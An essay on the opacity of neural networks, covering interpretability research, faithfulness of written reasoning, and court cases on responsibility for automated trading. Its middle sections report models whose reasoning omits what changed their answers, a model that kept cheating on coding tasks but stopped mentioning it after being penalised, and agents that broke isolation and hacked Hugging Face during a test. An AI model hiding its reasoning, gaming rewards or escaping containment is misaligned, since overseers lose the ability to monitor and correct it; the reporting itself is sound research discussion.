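In *On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks*, the computer scientist and philosopher Anders Søgaard (2024) distinguishes two kinds of opacity. A network is inference-opaque if experts can't tell by inspecting it why, in general, it gives a certain output for a certain input. It is training-opaque if they can't tell by inspecting it how its training data led to its parameters. A doctor can also justify a diagnosis in two ways, by pointing to a patch on the X-ray or by citing earlier patients with the same symptoms.

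Søgaard then looks for the cause of each. He takes a kind of model that everyone finds easy to understand, such as a small decision tree (a set of nested if-then questions), gives it one property that networks have, and considers whether it becomes opaque. Size makes it opaque, but curved or continuous functions and internal variables without an obvious meaning don't. A person can follow how four good words outweigh two bad ones in a short film review, but not a verdict that depends on thousands of words at once.

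Training-opacity has a different cause. Networks learn from small batches of examples, and the order matters. Suppose a single weight starts at 0 and learns from two examples, moving halfway towards the value each one calls for. One example calls for 1 and the other for 3.

| Order | After the first example | After the second |
|---|---|---|
| 1, then 3 | 0.5 | 1.75 |
| 3, then 1 | 1.5 | 1.25 |

The same data and training rule can produce different weights if the examples come in a different order. Søgaard argues that even a network with two parameters is training-opaque if nobody recorded the order of its millions of training examples. He also points out that a network could in principle get the same weights by chance, without training. It would be just as hard to interpret, so opacity about how a network works is independent of opacity about how it was trained.

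His claim about size needs a qualification. A child can understand a multiplication table with a billion entries, because one short rule gives every entry. Size makes a system hard to understand when people don't know such a rule. Søgaard partly allows for this when he compares explaining a network to summarising a book. A shorter summary is easier to take in but leaves out more. Removing 95% of the parameters from a million-parameter network still leaves 50,000.

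As Søgaard reports, the philosopher Florian Boge makes a similar distinction between "how-opacity", which concerns the way a network changes its function in response to data, and "what-opacity", which concerns what it has learned as a result. Boge considers what-opacity unique to deep networks. Søgaard doubts this, since other large learned models are just as hard to interpret, and he suspects that Boge's distinction doesn't quite match the earlier one. Boge's is more useful for scientists, who may want to know what pattern in the world a network has picked up as well as why it gave an answer.

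### Does Creel's scheme cover networks?

Creel's three forms of transparency concern the algorithm, the code and the run, but a network's weights don't clearly belong to any one of these. The program that multiplies the weights handles them as data, but they also determine the method, as code normally does.

In *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (2022), the philosopher Eamon Duede treats a neural network's weights as part of how it carries out its learned algorithm. He grants that a network is fully transparent as mathematics, since anyone can inspect all its weights. But its algorithm develops during training, so people don't know which one it is and can't say how the weights carry it out. In a later paper, Duede and Davey apply the same distinctions to training. The training procedure is transparent both as an algorithm and as code, and students in a first course often write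 parts of it themselves, but the trained network is transparent in neither way.

So the scheme covers networks if people apply it twice, once to the training program and once to the resulting network. This also shows a weakness in Søgaard's classification. He counts both his kinds of opacity as failures to know the algorithm, but his remedy for training-opacity is a complete training history, which is a trace. Someone who lacks that history still knows the training algorithm but does not know how it ran.

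### A network that adds by turning a dial

Researchers sometimes work out the algorithm a network has learned. In the best-known early case, Neel Nanda, Lawrence Chan and colleagues (2023) reverse-engineered a small network in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*. Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how the parts of a trained network produce its behaviour.

The network's task was addition modulo 113, which means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after dividing by 113. For example, 80 + 50 gives 17. The researchers trained the network on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible sums. At first it got those right and nearly all the others wrong, as if it had memorised the answers. Much later in training, it quickly became accurate on the others too.

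Nanda and colleagues found that the trained network treats each number as a position on a dial. Adding two numbers then means making one turn after the other, and going past the top takes care of the remainder, as it does when someone adds 7 hours to 8 o'clock and gets 3. The network had no dial, only multiplication and addition, but it could combine sines and cosines using an identity from school trigonometry:

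cos(wa + wb) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

Here a and b are the two numbers, and w = 2πk/113 is the angle for each unit, so that k sets how many times the dial goes round as the numbers run from 0 to 113. For every possible answer c, the network computes a score close to

cos(w(a + b − c))

This reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer. A single dial is not enough, because some wrong answers score almost as high. With k = 14, an answer that is eight too high scores 0.998. The network used five dials, with k equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five counted equally, the right answer would score 5 in total, and the answer that is eight too high would score only about 1.4.

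The researchers tested this account by removing frequencies from the network. It failed without the five frequencies, but removing the others did no harm. They could also see the trigonometric method developing during training, well before the network's accuracy on new sums jumped.

This network has more than 200,000 parameters, far too many to understand by inspection, yet its method can be described in a few lines. Elhage's hope that systems have a small core logic was justified here. But the training method did not determine what that logic would be. Ziqian Zhong, Ziming Liu and colleagues showed in *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) that small changes to the settings or starting weights can lead a network to add by a different method, or run several methods in parallel.

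### How a language model adds 36 and 59

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey, Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial language model, does addition. They built a more readable substitute for parts of the model out of "features", which are patterns of activity that tend to appear with something people can recognise, such as numbers ending in 6. They then traced which features influenced which others as the model produced an answer.

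For 36 + 59, researchers found two routes working at once. One estimated the sum as roughly 92. The other used only the last digits, 6 and 9, which give a number ending in 5. Together, these results give 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5.

When the researchers asked the model how it had added 36 and 59, it described the method taught in school, adding 6 and 9 to get 15 and carrying the 1. The researchers suggest that the model learned to explain sums from explanations people wrote, but during training had to develop some way of doing them directly. The explanation is easy to believe because it is a correct way to add the numbers, and checking the answer could not have shown that the model used a different method.

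Gyges describes related work in which language models seem to place numbers on a circle or spiral and add by rotating, much as the small network did. This is some evidence that findings carry over from one network to another, though addition is an unusually tidy task.

### How much researchers can explain in 2026

Lindsey and colleagues reported that their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even in those cases, it captured only part of what the model did. Anthropic said that understanding the results for a prompt of tens of words took a few hours of human effort. At three hours each, 1,000 short prompts would take one person about a year and a half of full-time work.

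One difficulty is that single neurons, the small units in a network, rarely stand for single things. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage et al., 2022) offers an explanation. In some of its small networks, two neurons stored five features as five directions, arranged like the points of a pentagon, so a person who examines one neuron at a time sees a mixture of features. The features interfere with one another, but the network loses little if they seldom occur together.

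Intervention gives stronger evidence than observation. Anthropic's researchers found a feature that was active when Claude discussed the Golden Gate Bridge and fixed it at a high value. As Gyges recounts, the model then brought up the bridge in conversations where it was irrelevant, which leaves little doubt about what the feature does.

But interventions can mislead too. Quanta Magazine reports that researchers have found many separate groups of components doing the same job. If either of two groups is enough, switching off only one changes nothing, so a researcher who tests them one at a time may conclude that neither matters. In other cases, when researchers switched off one part, other components took over its work. Testing components in combination would help, but 40 components can be combined in about 1.1 trillion ways. The Transmitter's *Trading places* notes that fully understanding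 a network's circuits can, in the worst case, require a number of interventions that grows exponentially.

*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) describes interpreting networks with billions of parameters as an unsolved problem. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026), better tools for observing networks have made the gap between seeing a feature and understanding the computation "larger and more subtle". It recommends that researchers distinguish between questions that neuroscientists learned to separate, such as what a component represents and whether later parts of the network use that information. For example, a feature for "ends in 5" might be active while a network adds two numbers but have no effect on the answer.

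In Boge's terms, most of this work concerns what networks have learned. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) observes that interpretability researchers have mostly described the mechanisms in trained networks, and that much work remains on how and why those mechanisms form. The dial-turning network is a partial exception.

Some people think explaining individual mechanisms would not be enough. *Explaining AI through Mechanistic Interpretability* argues that safety requires understanding how a trained system works as a whole. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a gap between low-level mechanisms and descriptions of behaviour. People explain each other's actions through beliefs and desires without knowing anything about neurons, but it is doubtful that such explanations suit networks as well.

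There may also be no short explanation to find. Gyges suggests that if training leaves nothing wasted, the only correct account of a large network could be the network itself. But as with Wolfram's irreducible processes, failing to find a shortcut does not prove that none exists. The dial-turning network also looked like just a long list of numbers until somebody worked out what it was doing.

### Written reasoning as a partial trace

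Many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer. This text is much easier to read than a list of 200 billion operations. It is also part of the computation, because each new token depends on the tokens before it. A model that writes down "the stock is 200" can use that number later, and on a long task it may have no other way to keep an intermediate result.

The text nevertheless records very little of the computation. If a model chooses each token from 100,000 possibilities, a token carries at most about 17 bits of information about the 200 billion operations that produced it. A model can also write down a different method from the one it used to reach an answer, as Claude did with 36 + 59.

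A model's written reasoning can also leave out what changed its answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues at Anthropic added hints about the answer to test questions. When a hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether the written reasoning mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 per cent of these cases on average, and DeepSeek R1 in 39 per cent. In the other cases, a reader who trusted the written reasoning would have believed that the model had worked out the answer without the hint.

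Training can make a model's written reasoning less informative, because a log used to reward or punish a system is no longer an independent record. Bowen Baker, Joost Huizinga and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI penalised a model when its reasoning mentioned cheating on programming tasks. After enough of this training, the model still cheated often but no longer wrote about it.

AI companies use "monitorability" to mean how well someone who reads a model's reasoning can tell what the model is doing. In September 2026 OpenAI said that monitorability had fallen in GPT-6 Astra, its new flagship model. Anyone who relies on reading the reasoning therefore has to test how informative it is for each model separately.

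Written reasoning is still worth reading because it can give useful warning of what a model will do, as when a model writes that it plans to delete a file and then deletes it. If the model doesn't mention deleting the file, that is much weaker evidence that it won't, because it may delete the file without writing about it.

### Reading 70,000 messages

Reconstructing a run can take a great deal of work even when the trace is in ordinary language. In July 2026, AI agents (language models that can take actions on a computer) broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an OpenAI test of hacking skills. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published an investigation about six weeks later. METR found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files.

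At one minute per item, one reader would need nearly 1,170 hours, or about seven months of full-time work. Investigators also have to work out which messages belong together, since an instruction in one message may explain an action that another agent took much later.

METR concluded only that, in the attack, the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test's scoring program worked, rather than to steal the answers. That caution was appropriate because, although the messages can support this reading, they are outputs of a network whose learned algorithm nobody has written down.

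### Results that don't depend on the network

For some purposes, people don't need to understand how a trained network works. Duede describes mathematicians who suspected a link between the geometric and algebraic properties of knots. They trained a network to predict an algebraic property, the signature, from the geometric ones. It was right about 78 per cent of the time, compared with about 25 per cent for guessing, so a link probably existed. They measured which inputs affected the predictions most and narrowed the search to three quantities. They then formed a conjecture, corrected it when they found counterexamples, and proved the corrected version.

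The proof does not mention the network, so the theorem would still be true if the network had been wrong, though the mathematicians would have wasted some time. Duede concludes that opacity does little harm when people use a network only to decide where to look, but matters when the network's output is the claim they have to justify. A bank has to justify such an output when it refuses a loan because of a network's score.

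Duede and Davey imagine a network that has never misjudged whether four colours are enough for a graph. Given the 1,834 graphs from Appel and Haken's proof, it reports within a minute that four colours are enough for all of them. An observer might be able to tell which graph the network was working on, but nobody could say how it was judging that graph. Duede and Davey therefore deny that its answer gives mathematicians the kind of knowledge that Appel and Haken's program gave them.

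They would accept the answer if the network also wrote out a proof and an ordinary program checked it. Only the checker has to be transparent, so the proof could be too long for anyone to read and the network could be as opaque as before. The checker could still have a flaw, like the one in Lean that let through the false disproof of the Collatz conjecture.

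## Responsibility: what is a person who knows the design taken to know?

Courts judging a trade often have to consider what somebody knew or intended, because that may determine whether a contract stands or a trader goes to prison. If a program made the trade while everyone was asleep, the most relevant knowledge and intentions may be those of the person who designed it months earlier.

### Ten bitcoins for one ether

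Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange in Singapore and used a program called the Quoter to act as the exchange's main market maker. B2C2, an English firm, traded there with a program that one of its directors, Maxime Boonen, had designed almost entirely himself. The Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020) describes how the two firms' software produced very strange trades.

On 13 April 2017, Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to update the Quoter. The Quoter could no longer read prices from other exchanges, so it stopped placing new orders to trade ether for bitcoin. An error message should have reported this, but its setting was switched off. Over the next six days, traders used up most of the old orders.

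Two customers had borrowed ether from Quoine. With so few orders left, the exchange's software calculated that they might be unable to repay and automatically bought ether for them at the best price on offer. Boonen's program normally worked out its prices from the 20 best orders on the exchange. Because it could not run without a price to start from, he had given it a fallback, or "deep price", of 10 bitcoins for one ether. The program now used this price. In 13 trades on 19 April, it sold about 309 ether for about 3,093 bitcoins. At the market rate of roughly 0.04 bitcoins each, the ether would have sold for about 12 bitcoins.

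Quoine reversed the trades the next day. B2C2 sued because completed orders were irreversible under Quoine's terms. Quoine's main defence was unilateral mistake. In Singapore, a contract is void if one side was mistaken about a fundamental term and the other side knew it. A court can also set a contract aside if the other side should have known about the mistake and behaved unconscionably.

Nobody at B2C2 knew about these contracts until after the programs had made them. They were still B2C2's contracts, since a firm that chooses to trade through a program is bound by the contracts the program makes. But there was no human state of mind at the moment of the trades for the judges to examine.

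### The programmer's reasons

The trial judge in 2019 compared the program to a kitchen blender. To find out what someone meant a blender to do, we ask the person who filled it and turned it on. The judge thought that for a robot or trading software, we should ask the programmer and consider what the programmer knew when writing the relevant part.

Four of the five appeal judges agreed but extended the period up to the moment of the contract. Otherwise, someone who discovered a customer's mistake could leave the program running to profit from it and still plead ignorance. The judges asked whether Boonen knew, or should have known, that only a mistaken trader would accept the deep price, and whether he was trying to take advantage of such a mistake.

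They found that he wasn't. Boonen knew that the order book might empty and that his program would then offer ether at the deep price. He had lowered that price twice, from "a very high number" to 50 and then to 10. But he thought a trade at that price unlikely and had not considered in detail how one might happen. He had not thought at all about customers who traded with borrowed money. The majority also held that the customers were mistaken about how the exchange would work, not about a term of the contract.

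Boonen knew from the design only that the program would quote a price of 10 bitcoins if the order book was empty. To know what happened on 19 April, he also needed to know that the book was empty and why. The majority was right not to treat knowledge of the design as if it included knowledge of what happened that day. Otherwise, anyone who wrote the Collatz rule would be taken to know that 27 needs 111 steps to reach 1.

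### Why it mattered that the program was deterministic

The judges relied heavily on Boonen's program being deterministic, meaning it always gave the same output for the same input. They added that it could not develop its own responses. A court could therefore trace a trade back to the code that produced it and ask the programmer why he had written that code.

The court's method needs a rule that somebody chose for a reason, which is a separate property from determinism. A trained neural network with fixed weights and no random choices can give the same output every time for the same input, but working backwards from that output leads only to weights that no person chose. The programmer of a quicksort that picks its pivots at random can explain every line, even though the program is not deterministic.

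The trial judge expected the law to develop further for computers that might be said to have minds of their own. *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law* addresses whose mental state should count when a non-deterministic AI makes a contract. The appeal judges mentioned the knowledge of "the person running the algorithm" as well as the programmer's, which suggests a possible answer. Someone who runs a learned system may not know how it sets prices but may know from its tests that it sometimes sets absurd ones.

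### Lord Mance's dissent

The fifth judge, Jonathan Mance, thought the trades should be reversible. He wrote that computers are "outworkers, not overlords", and that people who use them do not agree to be bound by an obvious breakdown.

Mance would have asked what a reasonable trader who knew what was happening would have thought. Boonen had more or less answered this himself when he emailed Quoine at 6.15 the next morning with the subject "Major Quoine database breakdown, please call us urgently". Mance objected that the majority's test was almost impossible to meet, because Boonen would have had to foresee this particular breakdown or believe that every possible trade at the deep price must be a mistake. He pointed out that the same trades could have happened if a mouse had eaten through a cable, and he did not think Quoine's carelessness justified giving B2C2 a windfall that it could return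 without harm to anyone.

The majority replied that both sides had agreed to trade without a last look at the terms, and that the email showed only what Boonen knew afterwards. The email also suggested that the trades had surprised him, which would be odd if he had planned them.

Mance's test depends on what a person would learn from a trace, while the majority's depends on what the designer knew. The advantage of Mance's test is that a firm can't profit from a fault merely because nobody was awake to notice it. The test is easy to apply when the price is 250 times too high, but if the price had been 30 per cent too high, two honest traders could read the same trace and disagree about whether it showed a breakdown or a sharp but genuine price move in a small market.

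An exchange can avoid the dispute by reserving the right to cancel trades at abnormal prices. Quoine had posted a notice to that effect on its website, but the courts held that it had not done enough to make the notice part of the contract.

### United States v. Coscia: a design as evidence of intent

Boonen's design helped to clear him of bad intentions, whereas a program's design helped to prove bad intentions in the American case against the commodities trader Michael Coscia.

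The charges included spoofing, which American law defines as placing an order with the intent to cancel it before anyone can trade on it. Coscia had commissioned two programs to do this, according to the prosecution, and used them for about ten weeks in 2011. The federal appeal judgment, *United States v. Michael Coscia* (Seventh Circuit, 2017), gives an example from copper futures, with prices in the exchange's units.

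| Step | Small order | Large orders on the other side |
|---|---|---|
| Selling high | Sell 5 contracts at 32755 | Buy at 32740, then 32745, then 32750 |
| Buying back low | Buy 5 contracts at 32750 | Sell 184 contracts at 32770, then 32765 |

The large buy orders made demand look strong, which helped Coscia sell his five contracts at the higher price. The large sell orders then made supply look plentiful, which helped him buy five back for less. The cycle took about two-thirds of a second. Coscia repeated it tens of thousands of times and made $1.4 million.

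To convict Coscia, the jury had to decide what he intended to do with the large orders. Fast traders routinely cancel orders, 98 per cent of them according to Coscia's lawyers. The court distinguished a lawful trader, who cancels only if something happens after placing the order, from a spoofer, who never wants the order to trade, as the law firm Davis Polk explains in *Spoofing Rule Governing Commodities Trading Survives Constitutional Vagueness Challenge*.

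The programs cancelled the large orders when a set time had passed (usually measured in milliseconds), when somebody had traded against part of a large order, or when the small order had been completely filled. An honest trader might want either of the first two rules. Prices go out of date quickly, and the five-line market-making program also replaces its quotes after every trade. Coscia said that cancelling after a partial trade reduced his risk. It is harder to find an honest reason for the last rule, because a trader who really wanted to buy 50 contracts would have little reason to stop after selling five others.

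The court considered the rules together and concluded, as quoted by LexBlog, that "these parameters clearly indicate an intent to cancel". The trading record supported that conclusion. On one group of exchanges, Coscia placed 24,814 large orders and traded on 0.5 per cent of them, while about 52 per cent of his 6,782 small orders were filled. The programmer, Jeremiah Park, also testified that Coscia had asked for something that would act "like a decoy". The jury convicted Coscia, the judge sentenced him to three years in prison, and the appeal court upheld the conviction and the sentence.

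Nobody could have watched those orders one by one, but Coscia didn't have to watch them to intend them, because he had chosen a rule that covered every large order. Kroll points out that software has a purpose, which makes its design evidence about the reasons of whoever asked for it. That person may not have written the code. In this case Park wrote it and appeared as a witness, while his client, Coscia, went to prison.

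### The responsibility gap

Both courts could ask why somebody had chosen a rule, but with a learned algorithm there may be nobody to ask. In *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias argued that nobody is responsible for some of the harm caused by machines that learn. We normally hold a machine's maker or operator responsible because they can predict and control what it does. A machine that keeps learning changes its own behaviour in ways neither can predict. It would be unfair to hold them responsible for what they could not predict or control, and the machine can't take responsibility itself. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or accept a gap in responsibility.

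One reply is that somebody still decided to use the machine. Kroll holds that whoever deploys a system is responsible for having judged it fit for use, even if they could not predict the particular thing it did. Wood and Rebera similarly write that when an AI system takes over a person's task, the responsibility stays with people, who can redistribute it but never eliminate it.

Boonen's case is a problem for Matthias's argument because Boonen could not predict the trades of 19 April either, although his program had learned nothing. If being unable to predict a run were enough to create a responsibility gap, ordinary programs would create one every day. Boonen differs from the maker of a learning system in that he could have found out from his own code what his program would do with an empty order book.

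Suppose another designer trains a neural network to make markets, and it learns to build up a huge stock of shares whenever a rival stops quoting. She understands the training procedure perfectly but could not have found this behavior by reading the weights. On Matthias's view, she is not responsible for the resulting loss. But she knew she didn't know how the network would behave when a rival withdrew. She could have tested it on days when that happened, or used a simple rule outside the network to limit how many shares it held. If she did neither, she made a bad decision and can reasonably be blamed for it.

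The reply works less well if she did everything right. Suppose that 500 firms each run a carefully tested trading program with a 1 in 10,000 chance of a serious failure per session. Each firm's decision to use its program might be reasonable. But over a year of 250 sessions, the firms together should expect about a dozen serious failures, and perhaps nobody would be to blame for any of them. The law can still decide who pays, since people often have to pay for damage without having done anything wrong.

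Recent laws have moved in this direction. In California, Assembly Bill 316, in force since January 2026, stops anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable. The European Union's 2024 Product Liability Directive goes further for products sold after 9 December 2026. It makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective software without proof of fault, and courts must consider a product's ability to keep learning when deciding whether it was defective. The directive covers only injury and property damage suffered by individuals, so it would not help a firm that lost money on a trade.

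### What a user who cannot follow the system should do

If people are held responsible for deciding to deploy a system, they need to know how to decide well. In their July 2026 paper, Wood and Rebera argue that users need practical judgment, good character and trained intuition in addition to technical explanations and written rules. Most of their examples are military.

They start from a presumption against using opaque systems. A commander considering one should first look for a deterministic system, or a subordinate who can take on the work. She should turn to the opaque system only if she would otherwise run out of judgment, which they describe as a limited resource that tiredness and stress use up. For example, she may be able to handle one front but expect to be overwhelmed if the enemy opens another. She could then let a system intercept incoming missiles by itself while she keeps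 making the other decisions herself.

The person deciding whether to deploy a system must also have some understanding of how it works, what mistakes it might make and how serious they could be. If she lacks this understanding, she should not deploy the system. If she understands only a little, she should limit where, when and how it can act. A superior should take the decision away from anyone who can't judge their own limits.

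Users can learn some of what they need by working with a system. Wood and Rebera compare this to how an animal handler learns to notice when an animal is about to do something unusual. This skill is limited by the range of situations the handler has seen.

The requirement to know a system's possible mistakes is sensible but hard to meet. Wood and Rebera warn that opacity may leave users unaware of what mistakes could occur. If so, their rule forbids more systems than they seem to intend, unless testing can reveal those mistakes. They also suggest that someone who has delegated tasks correctly should end the day with almost no judgment left, since otherwise the delegation was unnecessary. But a commander can't know in the morning how hard the afternoon will be, so a sensible one would keep some judgment in reserve.

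It may also be hard to hold someone accountable for a decision based on intuition. A court can ask which tests a commander read and which limits she set, but it can't easily check whether she sensed the situation correctly. Wood and Rebera see their approach as an addition to rules and technical safeguards, and it is much more convincing that way than it would be alone.

### What affected people are owed

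A bank could answer fully for using a scoring system and still leave a customer with no idea why it refused her. Vaassen (2022), in *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy*, argues that this is wrong even if the system is reliable and fair. People plan their lives around decisions about jobs, loans and college places. If they can't find out what affects those decisions, they can't prepare for them.

Vaassen thinks people need a causal explanation. Roughly, one thing explains another if changing the first, while keeping other causes fixed, would change the second or its likelihood. A person can understand such an explanation without knowing the mechanism, just as anyone can use a volume switch without knowing its electronics.

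Suppose a bank gives loan applicants two points for each year in their current job and one for every $10,000 of income, and subtracts three for each missed payment. An applicant needs five points to get a loan. A woman with one year in her job, an income of $40,000 and one missed payment gets 2 + 4 − 3 = 3, so the bank refuses her. She can act on the fact that one more year in the job would have given her five points and the loan.

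Here, the design is simple enough to supply the explanation. If the bank used a neural network, it could truthfully tell her that it had trained the network on 200,000 earlier loans, or give her a record of every multiplication, and she still wouldn't know why the bank refused her. It could help her more by rerunning the network, changing one detail of her application at a time, to find which changes would have led to a loan. The bank could do this even if nobody there understood the network.

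Such explanations have limits. People who stay longer in a job often also earn more, so changing one number at a time may describe an applicant who doesn't exist. The bank may also retrain the network before she applies again. And several changes might each have been enough, in which case the bank can choose which one to mention. It could mention an earlier missed payment, which is a true explanation but not one she can do anything about now.

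Critics such as Zerilli and colleagues, whom Vaassen discusses, object that we don't demand this much transparency from people. Nobody asks a hiring committee to describe what happened in its members' brains. Vaassen agrees, but a committee can tell a candidate that her references were weak, and he asks only the same of a machine. He wants people to have such explanations both before and after they apply, so they can decide what to study or what experience to get.

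He also argues that taking away people's control over their lives makes them less responsible for how things turn out. If a bank's network marks people down for changing jobs, and nobody outside the bank could have known this, it is unfair to blame a customer for having changed jobs.
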